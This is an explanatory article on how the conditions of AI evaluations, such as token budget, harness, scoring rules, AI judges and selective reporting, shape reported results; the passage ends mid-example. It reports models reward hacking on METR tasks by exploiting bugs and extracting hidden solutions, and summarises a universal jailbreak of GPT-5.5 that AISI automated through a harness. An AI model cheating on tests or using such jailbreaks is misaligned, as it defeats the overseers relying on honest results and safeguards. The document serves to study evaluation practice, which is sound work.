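# Who sets the conditions of an AI evaluation, and how that shapes what counts as passing

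## What are the conditions of an AI evaluation, and who sets them?

An AI evaluation is a test whose result is used to support a claim about what an AI system can do or how safe it is. Typically, researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can hack into a computer network. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying, or assess the developer's safety procedures. The results affect companies' decisions, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. A company that finds strong hacking ability may make the model refuse certain requests from the general public, and one that catches its model lying may disclose this or postpone the release.

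Every evaluation result depends on the test's conditions, meaning everything about the test that someone chose. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 programming problems, with one attempt and ten minutes for each and no internet access. Changing the problems or any of these limits may change the score, even though the model is the same. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) compares this to ordinary software testing, where a program that passes its test suite has passed only within the scope of that suite, and calling the program reliable adds claims that the suite didn't check.

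AI evaluation dates back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing proposed that a machine try to pass for a human in conversation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts this proposal, the Turing Test, as the first deception evaluation. For years companies mostly compared their models on standardised exams in mathematics, law or reading. Outside testing of the most advanced models is much more recent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, split off from another AI safety group in 2023, and governments set up an international network of testing institutes in November 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

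### The parties

The developer, the company that built the model, can test it before anyone else has seen it. The developer usually reports some results in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model.

An outside evaluator, or third party, tests a system it did not build. Many of the best known are nonprofits, such as METR or SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Others are commercial firms, academic groups or government institutes like the UK's AI Security Institute. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that lobbies for such bodies, estimates that there are a few dozen worldwide, according to NPR. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. The consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to supply some to Anthropic. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum,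 lists minimum conditions for an independent outside evaluation, and several evaluators have adopted it.

Governments test models and advise others on how to test them. The US standards agency NIST runs a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The agency's draft guidance on automated testing is for both developers and outside evaluators.

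Benchmark makers are also involved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can reuse to rank systems. Its makers may never test a particular model themselves, though some do both. The last group is the public that relies on the result. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) includes in this group the engineer choosing a model, the regulator deciding whether a product is ready and the journalist reporting on AI progress. Most of these people see the score but not the conditions under which it was produced.

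### Eight decisions

Take an invented test. Somebody wants to know whether a new model can do a week of a software engineer's work unaided. To get from that question to an answer, people have to settle eight things:

1. What claim should the result support?
2. Which tasks stand in for it?
3. Which version of the system goes into the test?
4. What harness and budget does the system get?
5. How do its answers become a score?
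6. What score or finding counts as a pass?
7. Who runs the test?
8. What do readers get to see?

The claim comes first because an evaluation's purpose shapes every later choice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide from the governments' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, opens its advice with this point. Here, both "week" and "unaided" are ambiguous. How much work fits in a week depends on who is doing it. METR times its tasks on skilled contractors who know no more about the project than the AI does, so a two-hour task in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the code would need less time. "Unaided" could mean no human contact for the whole week, or it could allow the feedback that any engineer gets from a manager. One of the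 method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), admitted that METR's tasks at that time could not be used to distinguish these readings, because none involved back-and-forth with a person. Whoever commissions or designs the test normally defines the claim, and in the view of Kalkar and colleagues, that is largely the developer for the most advanced models. Often nobody defines it. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half rested on a contested definition of what they measured, or on no definition at all.

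Benchmark makers usually choose the tasks, but they have had few that are long enough to represent a forty-hour week of work. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until recently were meant to take a human 16 hours or more. Understanding AI describes a typical long task in that suite, writing custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions, which would take a human about eight hours. Longer tests now exist, and the kind of task matters as much as the length. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the output must match exactly. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit that would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. An evaluator who picked that task would report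 that the model can do a forty-hour week's work.

But an engineer's week may also include deciding what is worth building. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. An evaluator could choose either sort of task for our test in good faith and get opposite answers.

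A developer can also use its own work as the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These tasks are realistic because they are the company's actual work, but they are internal, so an outsider cannot easily repeat the measurement. Anyone can use public tasks, but a model may have seen them in training. Test makers therefore sometimes keep a holdout set of questions secret from the developer to check whether a score reflects ability or preparation.

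The version tested can affect the result, because a single product name can cover both an early version and the released one, and the same model with its safeguards on or off. If our engineer's week includes fixing a security hole, a model with strict safeguards might refuse and fail. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want every evaluation to identify the exact system, including whether somebody has trained it further for a special purpose. Even that may not be enough, since different cloud providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities. An outside evaluator can choose among the versions on sale after release, but before release it tests the version the developer provides.

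The harness is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. In our test, it would let the model open files, run code and recover from a crash. Whoever runs the test builds or picks the harness, and doing this well is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a system's best possible performance or worst possible behaviour. METR tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks before starting the real ones. The International Network recommends the same separation, with perhaps 70 to 80% of the questions used for tuning and the rest for the final score, because if an evaluator tunes prompts on the final questions, the score reflects the tuning.

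The budget is the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money that the system may use on a task. If the budget is too small, a valid response can be marked wrong because it was cut off. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes valid responses that hit the length limit before they reach their answer. Software benchmarks often allow $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a human weeks, whereas one large MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Whoever pays for the computing sets the budget, and the test measures only what the system can do within it.

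For this reason, success is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A model that finishes the week's work without cheating can do that work, but one that fails may have been held back by a clumsy harness or too small a budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is hard to prove that a system *cannot* do something dangerous, because performance depends so heavily on the particular examples and prompt.

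A harness can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves, and a model may recognise a test without ever mentioning it. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK institute built their own harness, which imitated a coding assistant working inside Anthropic, because the conversations that a standard tool produced often looked unrealistic.

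Next, somebody has to score the work. The benchmark maker normally writes the rule, and whoever runs the test applies it and decides the odd cases. The rule might require only that our engineer's code pass automatic checks, or that a senior colleague be willing to accept it. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Runs in which the model cheats are even harder to score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, exploited bugs in METR's test environment and extracted hidden solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours half the time, depending on how METR treated those runs. METR trusted neither figure, but an evaluator who had to decide whether the model could do a forty-hour week's work would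 in effect have decided by choosing a rule about cheating.

The pass mark is the score or finding at which people treat a result as good enough, or as dangerous enough to require action. METR's main figure uses a success rate of 50%, and it also reports one for 80%, but readers decide whether to treat either rate as a pass mark. An AI that fails half of its week-long tasks could not replace an engineer, and METR's own author thinks that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. Someone worried about misuse might act on a far lower rate. For dangerous capabilities, developers often set the pass mark themselves. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as the point where two years of progress take one year.

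Who runs an evaluation depends partly on who is able to. The developer can test its own model at any time. METR needs at least one to two weeks because it runs every task six times, repairs whatever breaks, and has several people review suspicious runs. For an unreleased model, it also needs the developer's permission. Writing the test is, in principle, a separate job. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests written by a government alone, by a government with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies. They see a conflict of interest when companies assess their own models, and warn that the boundary between developing a test and conducting it can blur.

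The last decision is what to publish. A useful report of our test would give the exact version, the tasks, the prompts, the budget, the scoring rule and the uncertainty; *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends much the same. Developers often explain little in their system cards about how they reached their results. METR's policy for public models is to publish any estimate it can stand behind. The rules differ for work inside a company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that about 80% of a recent speed-up in the company's progress came from its own AI. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version.

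### Two kinds of authority, and a third

The developer has a say in nearly all the conditions of an evaluation, sometimes because it designs the test and sometimes because it owns something the test needs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls the first power design authority, which covers deciding what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the result. It calls the second infrastructure authority, which is control of the model access, computing power, data and money that a test requires.

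AfroBench, one of twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, shows how a party can have design authority alone. African researchers led the design of the benchmark, which covers 64 African languages. To run it, they relied on time-limited credits from two providers and had to apply for each separately. When the credits run out, the researchers still have their questions and scoring rules but no assured way to test next year's models. Adan and colleagues rate the project's independence as partial.

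Evaluators who reach a model through a commercial service usually have black-box access, so they see only its inputs and outputs. Some safety questions require white-box access, which extends to the model's internal workings. The developer decides whether to grant it, so neither more money nor a better evaluation design can guarantee it.

Design authority also brings epistemic authority. A party has epistemic authority on a question when others have reason to accept what it says about that question. For example, a patient has reason to believe a doctor about a rash because the doctor can recognise things the patient cannot.

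Test designers set the conditions because hardly anyone else can check the result. A manager who wonders whether a model can do an engineer's week of work will not hire contractors, time them on dozens of tasks and pay for a thousand runs. The manager uses the figure from someone who did, and with it accepts that person's definition of a week's work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the organisation maintaining a suite of tests also decides which abilities count, how much each weighs, how hard the questions are and when to retire them, and that these choices shape what investors and regulators believe about AI progress.

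METR is the clearest case. It had about 30 staff in April 2026, when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described investors poring over its chart of task lengths and AI companies competing to beat each other's scores on it. The people who made the chart trust it less. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task length at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the January note on the chart's limits, the writer had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little sense in caring whether one model was 10 or 20% above the last.

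## How much can the conditions alone change a result?

Researchers measure how much a condition matters by changing only that condition and rerunning the test on the same model. Some changes have little effect, while others double a score or reverse a ranking. The budget and the harness affect what the model does during the test. The scoring rule, the number of successes required, the scoring weights and the choice of judge can change the result after the model has finished, without a new run.

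### Budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the highest budget. One of the ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

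Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time a skilled human would need. Tasks that would take a human twice as long needed 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those would have shown the most ability.

The token budget can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. AISI estimates that the strongest models have an 80% horizon on cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which AISI has put at 12 hours. But another model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same change of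 budget, and both figures are well within the suite's range.

The token cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so AISI's trend line for the past year's models is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI still used the lower cap for the trend it published in 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the lower cap, the latest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate their horizon, and that a constant cap makes old and new models comparable. AISI accepts that the lower cap understates what the models can do.

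Larger token budgets raise scores on some benchmarks but not others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores on research-level mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual budget. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, AISI found that every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

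In half the runs, the study's software also helped the model by telling it whether each answer was correct and letting it try again, up to 999 times. Hackers get similar feedback because they can see whether a break-in worked. But someone who asks a model a hard factual question usually has no answer key, so a score achieved with this feedback on an exam of expert knowledge is weak evidence of how well the model would serve that person.

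### Harness

A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once. Some harnesses handle this through compaction, replacing the older part of the record with a summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's own cyber ranges with compaction, and concludes that a harness without it will understate what certain models can do.

Agent leaderboards have produced more dramatic cases. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind it ran every model in its own harness, CORE-Agent, so that it could compare them on equal terms, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, the company's own coding tool. The team checked, and got 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares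 the two harnesses for four models, and the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page supplies the exact score for Opus 4.1:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. The team isn't sure why, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions help weaker models but hinder stronger ones. If tuning is the reason, running every model in the same harness favours the models that suit it, even though it looks fair.

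Other gaps are about as large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the same leaderboard project in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The harness also changes the scores of recent models. Snorkel AI, a data company, publishes a benchmark of 101 tasks in which models build financial spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passes 15.8% of them in Codex, the company's coding tool, and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passes 7.9% in Claude Code, so Astra's pass rate is double Fable 5.1's or equal to it, depending on whether Astra runs in Codex or ChatGPT.

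Some of these gaps have more mundane causes, such as chance or a poor connection between the harness and the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the harness on 15 customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's score fell from 0.667 to 0.400, a loss of four tasks. The noise in a single trial was about two tasks, so chance could account for half of that drop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a harness that scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to a benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

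The best evidence that harnesses usually matter less comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three harnesses each on 642 programming tasks. For two of the models, only one of the six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the others. Overall, the task explained 32% of the variation in success and failure, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness's share is small partly because the tasks varied so much in difficulty, which also reduces the model's share, but the model still explained nine times as much of the variation as the harness did.

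The harness did change how many tokens the model used. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier case with a much larger gap in token use. On a command-line benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. If an evaluator sets a tight token budget, a wasteful harness can make a model fail tasks it would otherwise solve.

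Most likely, competent general-purpose harnesses often give similar scores, and very large gaps arise when a harness lacks something the task requires or doesn't suit the model. Nobody can apply a standard correction for the harness, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that none led consistently on its hard tasks and that the direction of the effect changed from one model to the next.

### The scoring rule

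CORE-Bench also shows how much a score can rise without any change in the model's answers. Carlini also pointed out several problems with the grading. After checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand, the team corrected its scores on eight tasks and removed a ninth, which had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The automatic grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and others because the question allowed more than one valid reading. These changes raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Hardly anyone had noticed the errors when the best system scored around 20%, because a grader can't wrongly reject a correct answer until a model gives one.

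Evaluators also have to decide whether to count successes that came from cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR first estimated a horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend. According to OpenAI, the horizon fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes, even though the model, harness and runs were the same.

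A few runs can move the estimate this far because METR's suite has so few long tasks. The problem was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

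None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR normally marks such runs as failures, which makes sense if the goal is to measure how much work a model can be trusted to finish. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how much a model cheats.

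### Attempts and weights

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and an evaluator gives it five tries. Its chance of passing is 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵) if one success is enough, 83.7% if it needs at least three, and 16.8% (0.7⁵) if all five must succeed. A developer that runs a test five times and publishes only the best run has in effect chosen the rule that one success is enough.

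This arithmetic assumes that a model is equally likely to solve every task, but real models' success rates vary from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Suppose it solves the inconsistent ones half the time, for an average of 50%. Over five attempts, it would then solve about 66% of the tasks at least once and 34% every time. A model with a 50% chance on every task would score 97% and 3%. How attempts are counted still matters for a model like GPT-5, but much less than the simple formula implies.

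For example, in ten attempts at each of two AISI cyber ranges, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones six times and Cooling Tower three times. The model passed both if one success is enough, only The Last Ones if it must succeed more often than not, and neither if it must succeed every time. For a test of dangerous ability, the one-success rule is usually the sensible choice, because an attacker can often try again. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. At three successes in ten, an attacker would need a little over three attempts on average, which may be cheap or prohibitive depending on the price of a run. A business that wants a model to handle its payroll unsupervised would care much more about whether the model succeeds every time.

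Weights come in whenever somebody combines several tests into one score. Take two invented models. Model A scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a medical one, while model B scores 65 and 80. If the coding test counts for a share *w* of the total, the combined scores are:

- A: 90*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 40*w*
- B: 65*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 15*w*

With equal weights, model B wins by 72.5 to 70. If coding counts for 60% of the total, model A wins by 74 to 71. The order flips when coding counts for about 55%. Further testing can't show which weight is correct, because that depends on what someone wants the model for. Equal weights are also a choice, even if they look neutral. The order can flip only if each model is better at something, so a reader who can see the separate scores can tell whether the weights decided the winner.

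### The choice of judge

A program can check whether code runs, but many other answers must be read to be graded, and evaluators increasingly use another AI model, called a judge, to do this. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models answer questions about pictures, then had each model grade all the answers, including its own, against a reference answer. The strictest judge accepted about 40% of the answers and the most lenient 72%, a spread of 32 points. The models' average scores ranged from 33% to 63%, a spread of 30 points. Changing the judge therefore moved a score about as much as changing the model.

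To test whether models favoured their own answers, the researchers corrected for how good each model was and how generous each judge was. For each pairing, they subtracted the answering model's average score and the average score the judge gave from the pairing's score, then added back the overall average. The result was positive for all eleven models when they judged themselves. The mean advantage was 2.6 points, or about 1.6 without one small model whose advantage was 12.9.

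All eleven judges were fairly small models that anyone can download, and a careful evaluator would probably not have picked the worst of them. The best single judge agreed with human graders on 92.5% of a sample of conversations, and a majority vote of all eleven agreed with them on 96%.

Two other studies found no significant favouritism, though neither is a strong test of it. In *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models carried out crimes in a text-based simulation while four judges estimated each action's chance of success. Only one of the 32 pairings matched a judge with its own model, and that score was 0.8 points lower than the other judges' ratings would predict. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested whether models do better on questions that their own company's model wrote. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on such questions, but with only 60 of them the difference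 was not statistically significant, and Gemini scored about 14 points lower. Software did all the scoring, so the study doesn't show how models behave as judges.

Tang and colleagues' data do support the other half of the finding, that some judges are stricter than others. The eight models' typical success rates ranged from 73% to 88%. The four judges' figures for one model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, ranged from 61% to 88%, although differences in how many tasks each judge covered may explain part of that range. Yet the judges largely agreed on which models were better, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 on the actions that all four assessed. The choice of judge may therefore matter more when a model has to reach a fixed pass mark than when the aim is only to rank models.

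### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for top school students. Each model solved five of the six problems without internet access and within the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. A full solution earns seven points, so each model scored 35 out of 42.

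The Olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they used for the students. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its solutions independently and settled each score once all three agreed. Grading a proof takes judgement, since a grader may deduct a point for a gap in the reasoning. Both entries scored 35, the cut-off for gold that year, so losing one point would have turned either gold into a silver. OpenAI published its proofs, which let other mathematicians look for gaps, but the company had chosen its own graders.

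In posts on the social network Mastodon that month, the mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, described how changing the rules could change a student team's result, even with good grading. The team's leader might give the students several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks and the internet. All six might work on the same problem together, with the leader offering hints and submitting only the best solution. If nobody succeeded, the team could withdraw without telling anyone. The students would still write the solutions themselves, but a team that would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under these. Tao therefore advised caution about comparing AI results with one another, or with students' results, unless somebody other than the competing teams had set the method.

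Some of these changes have close counterparts in AI testing. A time limit restricts a student far more than a company, which can run many copies of a model during the same four and a half hours. DeepMind also gave its model general hints on approaching Olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions to other problems. These conditions don't make the proofs less correct, and a model that can produce them has real mathematical ability. But calling the result a "gold medal" compares the model with students, who worked alone and without hints.

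### Which conditions suit which claim

Like the International Network's guide, the US standards agency's draft guidance tells evaluators to decide on an evaluation's purpose first, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). OpenAI's playbook is more specific. It recommends different conditions for claims about a system's strongest performance, claims that one system is better than another, and claims that safeguards work.

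To measure a model's strongest performance, the evaluator should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound. By this standard, 42% on CORE-Bench was a poor measure of what Opus 4.5 could do, and AISI's horizons at 2.5 million tokens are poor measures of how dangerous a model could be. An outside evaluator without the time or knowledge to find a good harness will also tend to underestimate the model.

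A safeguard test assumes a particular attacker. When AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to help with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place across a long exchange, even after the safeguards blocked a request. Someone typing prompts by hand might have found the safeguards much stronger. Testing with an unlimited budget can also mislead, because safeguards that only a government could afford to break may be good enough against ordinary criminals. OpenAI therefore wants the evaluator to state who the assumed attacker is and how much they can spend.

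A fair comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model. AISI's low cap makes more sense here, although McFadyen and colleagues would rather compare models over a wide range of matched budgets, because newer models may pull ahead only at high budgets. Choosing a harness is harder. OpenAI proposes either a shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones, and offers its open-source Codex as an example of a shared harness for coding. It also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they test the capabilities of OpenAI's models. Using Codex is reasonable for measuring what those models can do, since many of their users will have it, but harder to defend for ranking them against Anthropic's. If companies tune their models to their own tools, as the CORE-Bench team suspects, a comparison run entirely in Codex would favor OpenAI. Running every model in several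 companies' harnesses would reduce that advantage, but would cost several times as much.

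## How can a developer's own test mislead without a false statement?

A developer can publish only accurate results and still give readers a false picture of its model. It can run many tests, or test many versions of a model, and report only the best results. It can also choose a test that a bad model has a good chance of passing. Neither requires dishonesty. For example, a team that tries ten versions, releases the top scorer and publishes its score may sincerely believe that score.

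### The best of ten

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and luck makes each score vary independently around 1,200, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. A variant picked in advance would score 1,200 on average, but the highest of the ten scores would average about 1,215. If the top-scoring variant were tested again, its score would average 1,200. The expected gain from picking the highest score is 0.56 standard deviations with two variants, 1.54 with ten, 1.87 with 20 and 2.25 with 50, so most of the gain comes from the first few variants.

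Real variants usually differ in quality, so the top scorer tends to be a better model, but its score also tends to be higher than its true level. If the variants' true levels also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to luck rather than quality.

A developer can also mislead by choosing which tests to report. If it compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, each model will lead on about ten. The developer can then publish only its wins, in a table where every number is correct. Even if it reports only wins so large that luck would produce them one time in 20 on a given benchmark, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one, if the benchmarks are independent.

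### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023 and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

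*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. The researchers found that Arena let developers test anonymous variants in private and publish a score only for the model they released. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers saw no private variants from academic labs.

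The two sides disagree about how much this practice inflates scores. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten. Arena replied that the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about the variants. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, assumed identical submissions, so its figure measures only luck. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in quality, so their figure also includes real improvement and depends on how much the variants differ.

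The researchers also tested this on the live site by submitting the same small model twice, without telling Arena that the two entries were identical. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that noise. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of ten identical models would gain about 16 points and the best of 27 about 21. This much luck can move a model up several places where scores are close together, but it can't put a mediocre model at the top. Choosing between variants that really differ can raise the score more. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

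Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, said that "an experimental chat version" of the model had scored 1,417 on the Arena leaderboard. This was accurate, and the announcement did include the word "experimental", but the version that people could download was a different one. In a statement that Willison also collected, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. When Arena ranked the released version, it came in well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AiNews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged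 a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its rules on pre-release testing in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Both accounts could be right, since a service open to everyone still favours the companies that know about it and have many variants to test. Arena promised to state in its policy that every developer may submit multiple variants.

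It has also changed its rules. The September 2025 policy from LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, marks the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release. Collecting new votes is the right way to correct for luck, because it amounts to testing the winner again. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had added rules that would catch a case like Maverick's. A developer who wants a launch score for a model that isn't yet public must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

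Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. Readers therefore still can't tell whether a score comes from a company's only attempt or the best of 27. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, perhaps at three at a time. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address this point, and thought the unpublished scores would help people judge how well each company was doing.

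Fresh votes also don't remove any advantage a developer may gain by choosing or training a model to suit Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard. Arena also argues that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if readers take the score as a measure of which answers Arena's visitors prefer, not of general ability.

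### Designing a test to be passed

A developer that runs one test on one model and publishes the full result can still influence the verdict by choosing the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how large this influence can be when the audience is perfectly rational and knows exactly what is happening. In their example, a prosecutor decides which investigation to run before a judge decides whether to convict. The same numbers apply to a developer and a regulator.

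Suppose that 30% of new models are safe, and that the developer and the regulator both know this. The regulator approves a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the developer wants approval whether or not its model is safe. Without a test, the regulator rejects every model, because each has only a 30% chance of being safe. With a test that always shows whether a model is safe, the regulator approves the 30% that are.

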